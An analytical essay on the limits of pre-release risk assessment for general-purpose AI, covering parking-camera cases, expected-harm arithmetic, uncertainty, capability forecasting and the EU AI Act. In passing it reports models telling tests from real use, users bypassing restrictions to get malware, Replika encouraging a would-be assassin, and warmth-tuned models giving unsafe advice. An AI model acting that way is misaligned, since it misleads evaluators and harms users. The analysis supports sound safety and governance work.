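# Why risk assessment before release struggles with general-purpose AI whose uses are not yet known

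## What a risk assessment before release is meant to do

A risk assessment is a systematic procedure for working out how a product could cause harm, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and what would reduce it. An ex ante assessment takes place before the product goes on sale or into use. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on such assessments for decades, and AI companies, public bodies and regulators have borrowed the practice. The procedure normally starts from a known use, but general-purpose AI does not come with one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

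Amsterdam's parking checks are an example of a known use. The city describes them in the *Tax enforcement* entry of the Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that Dutch government bodies use. Cars with cameras drive past more than 190,000 parking spaces, an algorithm reads each number plate, and a national database shows whether the driver has paid or holds a permit. If not, an inspector looks at the photographs before the city sends a fine. The main risk the city names is that the algorithm and the inspector both misread a plate and someone gets a fine they do not owe. That person has six weeks to object in writing. Amsterdam rates the risk as low. Rotterdam names the same risk for its own camera cars in the register's *Parking control* entry, and reports that its impact tests found no residual risks.

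A chat assistant for a whole workforce is much harder to describe. One employee may use it to shorten meeting minutes, another to draft a letter refusing a benefit, and a third to rank job applicants. In *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, Lamchek and Trieu (2026) used interviews to study a trial of one such assistant, Microsoft Copilot, run by Australian government agencies. The agencies relied largely on staff to check its output, and also on readiness tests and assurances in the vendor's contract. In a table of generative AI risks and known remedies, Lamchek and Trieu list the remedy as "unknown" for the risk that the tool spreads data too widely inside an organisation.

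### The steps, and why they depend on the first

Standards bodies divide the procedure in slightly different ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists five stages. In planning, the assessors describe the intended use and its setting and set a limit on the risk they will accept. In identification, they look for what could go wrong. In analysis, they assign each possible problem a likelihood and a severity. In evaluation, they compare the result with the limit, and in mitigation, they reduce the risk until it meets that limit. Engineers call the risk before mitigation the inherent risk and the risk afterwards the residual risk. The final decision is about the residual risk, and it can be to reject the product. For example, public agencies in New South Wales and Western Australia, which must assess their own AI projects, can proceed,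 add protective measures or stop.

An assessor can complete every stage of the assessment for the plate reader. Counting misread plates gives the likelihood of an error. The severity is measured by the charge, which national rules capped at 78.80 euros in 2025. The mitigations are the inspector and the objection procedure, and the assessor can check how many errors get past them.

With the chat assistant, the assessor's trouble at the first stage causes trouble at every later one. If the assistant invents a sentence in a summary of minutes, somebody has to correct it, but if it does so in a letter about a benefit, somebody may lose their income. The severity therefore depends on the task, and the likelihood depends on how often staff give the assistant that task. The value of having a person check the output also varies, because someone who sat through the meeting will spot the invented sentence,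 while a junior clerk who does not know the benefit rules may miss it. Lamchek and Trieu found that end users often lack the time, knowledge and experience to do this checking.

Limits on acceptable risk raise the same difficulty. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours on average. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. Both limits are set per hour or year of operation, which makes sense because what an aircraft or a power station does in that time is well understood. A similar limit is hard to set for a chatbot because an hour of chat has no fixed content.

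Assessment guidance and forms are also written for a known use. Under *Risk assessment for use of AI*, the Australian government's guidance for its agencies, an assessment should reflect the intended scope, function and controls of the "use case". *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, a classroom study from 2023, tested three existing forms by giving participants a one-paragraph description of a possible AI system and having them complete one of the forms. Participants given a general-purpose technology reported, for all three forms, that some parts did not seem to apply. This complaint was most common with the Canadian form, which has a section for the desired end use. One participant, working on Microsoft's form, could not choose a single answer about the role of humans because several fitted. Some participants completed the form by assuming a narrower product than the one described, which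 left the actual product unassessed. A classroom exercise with so little information cannot show how experienced assessors would cope, but the mismatch it found is in the forms.

A known use does not guarantee a good description of it. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), estimated that Dutch councils send out 3 to 5 million parking fines a year on the strength of camera cars, and that more than 10% of them are wrongful. That makes at least 300,000 a year. Misread plates are not the main reason, since plate recognition is generally accurate. The camera misses the circumstances. As DutchNews.nl (2026) reported, a driver may be loading or unloading, or may have put a disabled parking permit at the front of the car, where the camera does not register it. The authority found that councils often take the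 accuracy of plate reading for the accuracy of the whole process. Describe the task as reading plates, and the hazard is a misread plate. Describe it as deciding from photographs who owes money, and the disabled driver comes into view. (The authority surveyed ten councils and did not name them, so its estimate is no measure of Amsterdam's or Rotterdam's own error rate.)

Ziosi and colleagues note that assessors often have to return to scope and objectives after looking for risks, so they need not get these right the first time. This works well enough for parking, where a council can add permits and loading to its description, count the wrongful fines and start again. For the assistant, each return may add a use without bringing the list of uses closer to complete.

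### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Some of a risk assessment can be done before a system's uses are known, and a distinction from disaster research helps show how much. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) divides risk into three components, all of which must be present for there to be any risk. The hazard is the source of potential harm, including its magnitude and often its probability. Exposure covers the people and things the hazard could reach, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to it. For a volcano, the eruption is the hazard, the people and buildings nearby are the exposure, and vulnerability depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans.

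The main source of risk, whether hazard, exposure or vulnerability, differs between AI systems. A program that looks for skin cancer poses a grave hazard because a wrong diagnosis can kill. Software that recommends videos and advertisements has little effect on any one person, but almost everyone online is exposed to it. A social robot in a care home meets few people and seldom injures them, so the main concern is that the residents are vulnerable.

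Without knowing the use, a provider can study only the hazard of the three, and only part of it. It can measure how often a model invents facts, whether it will write malicious software on request, and how easily a user can bypass its restrictions through prompting. The model has those properties in every application. But Zanotti and colleagues describe language models as "multi-hazard systems", in which an error becomes a misdiagnosis in one application and a financial loss in another, and the provider cannot learn which of these will occur by testing the model alone. Exposure and vulnerability are facts about the people around the system. A provider can count or cap its accounts and still not know how many of its users are children, or how many patients will receive a letter that the assistant wrote.

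Standard tests can miss even the hazards that a provider is able to test for. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

### Who can assess what

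Most hazard tests are run on a model, the trained program that produces the output, but people use a system, which combines the model with an interface, tools and settings. The difference can be large. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it gave people a new, free and simple way to use an existing model that it had tuned for conversation. The underlying technology was not dramatically new, but ChatGPT had a million users in five days. Testing the older model would have revealed many of the same hazards, but not how many more people would be exposed to them.

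Responsibility is similarly divided between the provider, which develops the model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Microsoft provides Copilot, and the Australian agencies deployed it. The provider knows what its own tests found and what data it trained on, and Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this information never leaves the company. The deployer knows its staff, its files and the public it serves. Neither can do the other's half of the assessment, and the person who has to fix a problem may be unable to do either half. In Lamchek and Trieu's table, for example, misinformation arises while the developer trains the model, but the employee who uses the model has to catch it.

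The roles can also overlap. Ziosi and colleagues note that some firms both develop and provide these systems, and that a customer who trains a model further for its own sector is no longer simply a user. They found no standard way to list which products depend on which others. Even with parking, where the task is clear, Dutch councils that buy the service from private firms lose some control over the safeguards but remain responsible for the fines.

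### Why anyone assesses beforehand

A company can repair a fault after release, and a court can award damages. Both have better information by then, because an analyst can see who suffered harm and how much. Zanotti and colleagues call this ex post analysis, and it informs assessments of later products.

The first reason to assess risk before release is that neither repairs nor compensation can undo some harms, such as a fatal misdiagnosis or an attack with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. Damages are also an unreliable remedy because it is often hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firm that built the application,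 the deployer and the user.

The other reason is that a widely used product is hard to withdraw. A few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it, and repairing it disrupts the same services. Bengio and colleagues add that the measures available after deployment have had limited effect.

David Collingridge stated this problem in its general form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy's reconstruction of the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. In the early years they can change it but do not know enough about its effects. By the time they do, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". His example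 was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, cars were everywhere. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law review article, attributes the difficulty of late changes to the way people and institutions organize themselves around a technology, until some groups have an interest in keeping it as it is.

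Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to forecast better, and recommended making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and reversed easily. Zanotti and colleagues consider one such decision, releasing a system first to a limited number of users. But they also point out that some risks may emerge only when a great many people use the system.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without estimating how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such an estimate, but Croy replies that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This seems right, and it matters for chat assistants because a company that releases its tenth model has watched people use the first nine. Determining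 how much of that experience carries over to a more capable model requires evidence, and Collingridge's argument does not settle it.

### Two forms of the thesis

Some might conclude from the difficulty of unknown uses that assessment before release cannot work for general-purpose systems. Khlaaf (2023) comes close to this view in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argues that these models lack a defined operational envelope, meaning the conditions under which a system should behave properly, and that this has made the evaluation of their risk "intractable" because there are too many applications and therefore too many risks. Her remedy is to define the envelope, so she rules out assessing a model for every use at once but thinks assessment is possible once somebody has narrowed the use. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) makes a milder claim, listing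 the lack of a clear purpose and the variety of uses among the challenges that personal chatbots pose for traditional methods.

The weak claim is that assessment before release works for some risks but needs other measures alongside it for the rest. Bengio and colleagues support this claim. They hold that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail, and that testing has become less reliable as models more often distinguish tests from real use. But the companies that added safeguards against biological misuse did so because of such tests. Zanotti and colleagues also say these risks are extremely difficult to predict, and conclude that monitoring has to continue.

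A missed harm does not prove the strong claim. Dutch councils overlooked a large source of wrongful fines in a number-plate reader, a tool with one task, and nobody concludes from this that such a tool cannot be assessed. The strong claim requires that a favourable finding before release gives buyers no reliable information about their own risk, whatever the provider tested. It fails if some findings hold across most uses. The weak claim has little content until its defenders name the risks that an assessment can catch in advance. Their best candidate is probably help with biological weapons, because that danger depends mainly on what a malicious user can learn from the model and hardly at all on how everyone else uses it. However, the 2025 tests only failed to rule the danger out.

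## How unknown uses undermine the estimate of risk

An assessor who has a likelihood and a severity for everything that can go wrong can combine them into one figure, the expected harm. For a product with many uses, the figure is a sum:

R = Σ n(u) × p(u) × s(u)

For each use u, n(u) is how often it occurs in a given period, p(u) is the chance of harm each time, and s(u) is how severe the harm is. The assessor multiplies these three numbers for each use and adds up the results (Σ). Amsterdam's parking scanner needs one term in this sum, but a chat assistant needs a term for everything people do with it. The assessor can be wrong about which uses to include, how common each one is, or how much harm it does in its setting.

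### A worked example

A hypothetical assistant handles 10 million conversations a week. Its provider expects 60% to be drafting, 30% coding and 10% questions about health, and estimates that these uses cause 1, 2 and 20 harms per million conversations, respectively. The example treats all harms as equally severe, so the forecast is 32 harms a week. After release, some people start using the assistant for companionship, a use nobody had listed. Companionship grows to 5% of all conversations, while drafting falls to 55%, and it causes 200 harms per million conversations.

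| Use | Harms per million | Forecast share | Forecast harms | Actual share | Actual harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 1 | 60% | 6 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Coding | 2 | 30% | 6 | 30% | 6 |
| Health questions | 20 | 10% | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| Companionship | 200 | not listed | none | 5% | 100 |
| Total | | 100% | 32 | 100% | 131.5 |

The actual total is about four times the forecast, although the provider got all three of its harm rates right and 95% of conversations went to uses it had listed. The error comes from half a million conversations moving from drafting, which causes 1 harm per million conversations, to companionship, which causes 200. This adds 99.5 harms. If companionship had the same harm rate as drafting, the forecast would have been correct even with companionship left off the list.

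The other two mistakes affect the total less in this example. If health questions had made up 20% of conversations and drafting 50%, the total would have been 51. If the health share had been right but the rate had been 40 per million, the total would have been 52. With other numbers, either mistake could be the largest of the three, but both are easier to find because the provider can count health conversations and follow up on what happened to the people who had them. The provider will not count companionship conversations until someone thinks of that category.

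A trial before release might not reveal the problem either. In 10,000 conversations, the expected number of harms is 0.03 under the forecast mix of uses and 0.13 under the actual mix, so the trial would probably find no harm in either case (the chances are about 97% and 88%). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. It estimates the probability that each test query produces a bad response, and shows that the highest probabilities observed grow predictably with the number of queries. This made it possible to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume tested. The method improves the estimate of p, but it relies on a sample of queries, and a sample without companionship conversations is a poor basis for forecasting failures in them.

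Even a correct total for expected harm can mislead, because very different risks can have the same total. A weekly one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that harms 32 million people has the same expected harm as a fault that harms 32 people every week. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) object to multiplying probability by consequence for this reason in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that grew out of work on nuclear power. They define risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and its damage, and draw it as a curve showing how likely the damage is to exceed any given level.

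### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown outcomes

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as with a fair die, from uncertainty, where they do not. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, extended the distinction. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* summarizes his scheme as depending on how much people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each. Under uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but have "no firm basis for probabilities", as Stirling puts it in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*. Under ignorance, they cannot list all the outcomes. He adds a fourth condition, ambiguity, in which people disagree about what the outcomes are or how to value them.

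Even when a provider can list a use in advance, it may not be able to estimate how often that use will occur. A provider that has counted conversations with its last model has something close to known odds, and so faces risk, as long as people use the next model in much the same way. A provider with a new kind of product has no such record and faces uncertainty. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati give the example of users who bypass a model's restrictions to write malicious software. Anyone who knows that the model writes code can foresee this, but the three authors see no clear way to give it a probability before large-scale release. Frequencies can also change quickly, which makes even an easily foreseen use such as cheating hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues note in an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that cheating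 with AI in education went from negligible to widespread within a year.

The harm from a listed use is partly a risk, because testers can measure how often a model gets a defined task wrong. The consequences of those errors are usually uncertain. Companionship adds ambiguity, because people disagree about whether a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening is being harmed or comforted, so the figure of 200 per million depends on who does the counting.

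Assessors may also not know which events belong on the list. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI, argues that these systems bring both Knight's uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown, and a deeper kind, in which nobody can even conceive of all the relevant events. Other gaps in a list are shallower, because someone else knows what is missing. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to put his hand in his mailbox, because he didn't know there was a rattlesnake inside. The people who put it there did know. Likewise, users who turn to an assistant for company know they are doing so, and the provider could have asked them.

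Some statisticians think risk can be calculated despite these problems. *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, an article on the governance of synthetic biology, reports the Bayesian position that subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief, are the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. It also reports the reply that there may be no firm basis for confidence in those numbers. Kaplan and Garrick side with the Bayesians, writing that with too little data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." They extend this to scenarios nobody has thought of. The analyst adds an "other" category to the list and estimates its frequency from the years of experience in which no such scenario has occurred.

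*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for food safety assessment in Europe, holds that assessors cannot quantify their uncertainty about a question that is not well defined. An AI provider therefore cannot quantify its uncertainty about "What will people think of next?", but it may be able to do so for "How many people will unlisted uses injure in the first year?" once it has said what counts as an injury and which uses are on the list.

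The estimate for "other" would still rest on little evidence. Reactors of similar design accumulate years of comparable operation, and each year without a surprise lowers the estimate for "other". A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessors could not, so their uneventful record is weaker evidence about its risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests leaving an ample buffer for such "unknown unknowns". In the worked example, an adequate buffer would have been 99.5 harms, three times the provider's estimated total. With a buffer that large, the result depends mostly on the guess about "other" rather than on the careful estimates for drafting and coding.

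Kaplan and Garrick also answer critics who distrust any incomplete list. They argue that the alternatives to a nuclear reactor have incomplete lists too, so incompleteness alone cannot decide against the reactor. This argument is fair for choosing between power stations, but it is weaker when a council must choose between a general assistant and a program that does one job, because those options differ in how much their lists are likely to leave out.

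### Predicting what a model will be able to do

People can only use a model for tasks it can do at least passably, so a forecast of its capabilities would help to complete the list of possible uses. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explains why such forecasts are difficult. A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but particular skills may appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal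 average.

A finished model may also have abilities that nobody has looked for. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each would commit another crime. They oppose this use of the models, and chose it as an example of a harmful task that language models did not normally perform. The largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk score designed for the job. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

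Later research has mostly supported the distinction between general progress and particular skills. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest it jumped, fell, rose and fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment, and one test of common-sense questions showed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another. Lourie and colleagues say better methods may solve the problem, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

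Overall ability is easier to project. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on a common scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It projects a further gain of 1.8 units over three years, but warns that such a simple forecast may be wrong.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even when their size or design differs. If this holds generally, a developer can test one such model and apply the findings to another. This helps less with a successor that has a lower loss or different training data, and Lourie and colleagues accept that capabilities can be hard to know in advance. So a developer can be fairly confident that its next model will be better without knowing everything it will be better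 at. Even a developer that knew every capability would not know how people would use the model. Any model that can draft a friendly letter can probably also keep someone company, but whether people use it that way depends on what they want.

### Measuring accuracy and bias without a fixed task

The remaining unknown is how much harm a use does, which is disputed in the case of policing. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that general-purpose AI removes the conditions under which developers used to measure accuracy and bias. Those conditions hold for a face-matching program, which either pairs the right photographs or does not. Its developers decide what counts as correct before they build it, so they can count its errors and compare error rates across ethnic groups. The results are also informative for the next police force, because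 it will use the program for the same task.

There is no agreed standard for judging a page of prose that a model writes about a child at risk. The page may mislead even if every fact in it is right, because the model left out one piece of evidence or gave another too much weight. The wording can also be biased, as when a model calls one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Comparing error rates would not reveal this, and reading thousands of outputs closely may be impractical. The findings from such a reading would also apply to only one version of the model.

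Relins and Birks make four recommendations. Official guidance should separate narrow from general-purpose AI and treat every tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, even if it is packaged for a narrow use. Police forces should choose a narrow tool where one is feasible. They should pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is enough evidence about specific policing tasks. An independent body should produce that evidence and have the power to authorise or suspend uses.

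The argument is stronger against providers than against deployers. A police force can choose one task, define the right answers and count the errors, and the same two researchers have shown how. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), Relins and Birks used a small language model to search 2,977 incident logs from a British force for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The model labelled each passage five times, and a human reviewer checked 250 of the 3,850 passages.

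When the model found no evidence of a problem, the reviewer agreed more than 96% of the time. Its positive labels were less reliable. The reviewer accepted 16 of the 34 reviewed passages that the model had marked as strong evidence of substance misuse. The model also mistook hotel stays for homelessness and hospital visits for mental illness. Based on the raw labels, 12.8% of incidents involved substance misuse, but Relins and Birks lowered the estimate to 5.0% after correcting for the errors. They conclude that the corrected totals are defensible as estimates for a whole area, but that the labels should not be trusted in individual cases.

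An assessment before use should produce findings like this one, which concerns a general-purpose model. It can also test for bias. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024), an earlier study with Charlie Lloyd, tested for demographic bias on Boston police reports with counterfactual comparisons, changing a detail about a person and checking whether the label changed. The British study used a model with 8 billion parameters because the secure computer could not run a large one, so its error rates are little guide to those of the best models of late 2026. A police force could apply the method to those models too.

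Relins and Birks also object to human review as a safeguard, arguing that a reviewer who checks an analysis properly repeats the work the machine was meant to save. That is a serious problem if someone must check every output, but a sample is enough to estimate an error rate, and theirs covered about 6% of the passages. The harder objection is that their task had a short list of permitted answers. To measure summaries in the same way, a police force would first have to get its reviewers to agree on what a good summary contains. This would take more work and give less exact results, but it does not seem impossible. Relins and Birks call sufficient evidence about specific policing contexts "a concrete and achievable standard".

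That phrase is in some tension with their advice to disregard the packaging, though the advice is sometimes right. Ganguli and colleagues cite *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. An error rate measured on fantasy stories would not have covered those conversations. The police classifier is different because it takes in logs and outputs a label, and officers cannot type other requests into it. A deployer that restricts the input and output in this way has fixed the task, but a policy on permitted uses does not fix it if staff have an open chat window. Microsoft, as the provider of Copilot, is in a worse position than either kind of deployer because it cannot define the right answer to everything its customers' employees will ask.

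### Bounding the worst case

For some severe harms, a provider may not need to know how a model will be used. It can instead assess the worst that a capable, malicious person could do with the model. If experts with plenty of time and full access cannot get any real help from a model in making a biological weapon, the chance that the model contributes to such an attack is close to zero in every conversation. Capability thresholds, which trigger extra protections when a model reaches a stated level of ability, depend on this reasoning.

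The same reasoning works badly for ordinary harms. In the worked example, total harm cannot exceed the number of conversations multiplied by the harm rate of the worst use. With companionship as the worst use, the ceiling is 2,000 harms a week, which is about fifteen times the actual figure and too high to help much. A provider that had not thought of companionship would have taken health questions as the worst use and set the ceiling at 200. The actual total of 131.5 is below that only by luck. If companionship had made up 10% of all conversations, with the increase coming from drafting, the total would have been 231. This kind of ceiling therefore needs a complete list of uses, as the forecast does. The weapons test avoids the problem because it checks for an ability the model would need in order to contribute, whatever reason the user gives for asking.

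The test can still miss an ability that the model has. Ganguli and colleagues warn that some capabilities stay hidden until someone supplies the right input, and that further training by customers can expand what a model does. If experts fail to elicit an ability, that is therefore good evidence that the model lacks it, but not proof. If they succeed, the provider knows that a grave harm is possible but not how likely it is. On Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, "maximum possible damage" is one endpoint, and the same maximum is compatible with very different probabilities.

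The bound does not cover harms that are small individually but large in total. Relins and Birks describe an AI summary of an incident report that looks like clerical help until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. They argue that if every officer drafts reports and summarises evidence with the same model, the combined effect on what a police force knows and decides could be profound and very hard to audit, even if each use seemed low-stakes. The harms from companionship also require no dangerous capability, only a model that can hold a pleasant conversation, and their number depends on how many people turn to it and how those people are faring when they do.

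## How EU law handles AI without a fixed purpose

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to be assessed before release, depending on their purpose. This approach comes from safety rules for ordinary goods. General-purpose AI did not fit it, so legislators added separate rules for models while negotiating the bill. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees their application, is now trying to decide what purpose a chat assistant has.

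### Purpose in product-safety law

The same product can face different safety requirements depending on what its maker sells it for. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. Manufacturers must follow one European standard if they sell the fabric for roads and another if they sell it for dams. Purpose also matters when a buyer complains. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised. That difference would not usually justify a return, but the seller had offered the pony for competitions that it was too tall to enter.

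Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines the intended purpose of an AI system as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider's advertising therefore counts as evidence of the purpose. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. If a company sells a tool for summarising meeting minutes and a manager uses it to pick the best candidate from a set of CVs, that is probably foreseeable misuse.

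A system's purpose also determines whether it is "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can qualify because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as the software in a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

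Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a four-step risk-management process, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. First, the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. Second, it estimates and evaluates the risks in that use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Third, it uses monitoring data collected after release to evaluate other risks. Fourth, it adopts measures against the risks identified in the first step.

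Read literally, the duty to adopt measures covers only risks from the intended purpose, because the text refers back to the step of identifying those risks and leaves out misuse. Under the Act's broader preamble, providers should mitigate known and foreseeable risks in light of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to the European Commission's *Recital 65* page. A preamble guides the courts but does not create duties by itself, so providers have a firmer obligation to address risks from a use that counts as part of the purpose than from one that counts as misuse.

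These requirements are demanding but clear for a CV sorter. The provider knows what the tool is for, can guess how recruiters might misuse it, and can test it on job applications. The provider considers a use that nobody foresaw only if monitoring after release reveals it.

### How general-purpose AI entered the bill

The Commission set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020, four months before OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose. Its April 2021 proposal still assumed that every system had a particular purpose. Boine and Rolnick attribute this to path dependence, meaning that earlier choices steered later ones. The debates before the White Paper had been about narrow statistical tools, such as the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending, and the proposal suited those tools well.

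The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, changed its position twice. In November 2021 it proposed that a general-purpose system should count as having no intended purpose, so that selling one would not trigger any of the Act's duties. Whoever put the system to a high-risk use would become its provider. In May 2022 the Council instead proposed that the original providers should meet most of the high-risk requirements if people might use their systems in high-risk settings, unless the providers had explicitly excluded such uses in the instructions or accompanying information. By November 2022 the Council had kept some of these duties but deferred them until a later act, based on a consultation and an impact assessment, could specify how they would apply. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Council settled this text.

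Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) criticised the Council's approach in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* because it would require a provider to assess the risks of every possible high-risk use of its model. They considered this unworkable for something so versatile and wanted the high-risk rules to cover particular applications rather than the underlying model.

Boine and Rolnick agree that the task is impossible for providers, and not only because there are so many possible uses. Many of the duties also apply while the system is still in development. For example, a provider must choose training data whose statistical properties suit the people on whom a deployer will use the system. A geotextile maker can adapt its fabric to roads or to dams, but the developer of a general-purpose model would need different data and methods for each application from the start, and the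 result would no longer be a general-purpose model.

Boine and Rolnick do not conclude that the duties should pass to deployers. Many deployers of high-risk systems are schools, courts and local authorities. To comply, a local authority would need access to the training data to check whether it represents local people, enough information about the model to write the technical documentation, and in most cases the means to train the model further. They expect that some deployers would ignore the law and others would avoid the technology.

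The impossibility argument is convincing for duties that a provider must meet during training, but less so for testing. A provider can measure how a finished model ranks job applicants, much as Relins and Birks measured how a model labelled incident logs. Annex III is also a finite list, so covering every high-risk use is a smaller task than covering every use. It is still a very large task, because ranking nurses in Portugal and ranking warehouse staff in Poland fall under the same entry but may need separate tests.

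Boine and Rolnick also point to harms that a list of high-stakes settings would miss. The companion chatbot Replika encouraged a man who tried to assassinate the Queen of England in 2021. He was using it for companionship, a use Annex III does not cover.

### Rules for systems and rules for models

The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position when ChatGPT appeared. Its June 2023 text added duties for developers of the underlying models, who would have to show through design, testing and analysis that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks. Boine and Rolnick warned that this left companies to judge their own models. Companies with very similar models disagree sharply about the danger, and a company that reports more risk may reach the market later than one that reports less.

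The final Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A company that develops a model and sells a chat assistant built on it can fall under both sets of rules.

Under Chapter V, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it and, with some exceptions for open-source models, give companies that build on it the information they need to understand what it can do. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. A model is presumed to be in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train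 it. The Commission can add other models and may consider, among other factors, how many people and businesses use them.

None of these duties depends on an intended purpose, so they suit dangers such as help with biological weapons better than harms from uses such as companionship. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health and society as a whole, but the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could therefore argue that companionship falls outside the rules for models as well as Annex III.

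The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission treats as a way to comply with Article 55, sets out a procedure for doing so. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company that signs must identify its model's systemic risks and write scenarios describing how the model could cause each harm. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company then tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. It reports the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

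The assessment continues after release. Signatories must gather information from sources such as user feedback and incident reports, and give independent evaluators access to the model. They must update their report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance because people are using the model in materially different ways. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code therefore takes actual use into account, mainly as a reason to revise an assessment that began from capabilities.

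The Code also requires a company to decide who does this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a signatory must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have enough money, staff, information and computing power. A company that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but one that follows the Code does not get this presumption. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and according to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not asked for one by October 2026.

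### When a general assistant counts as high-risk

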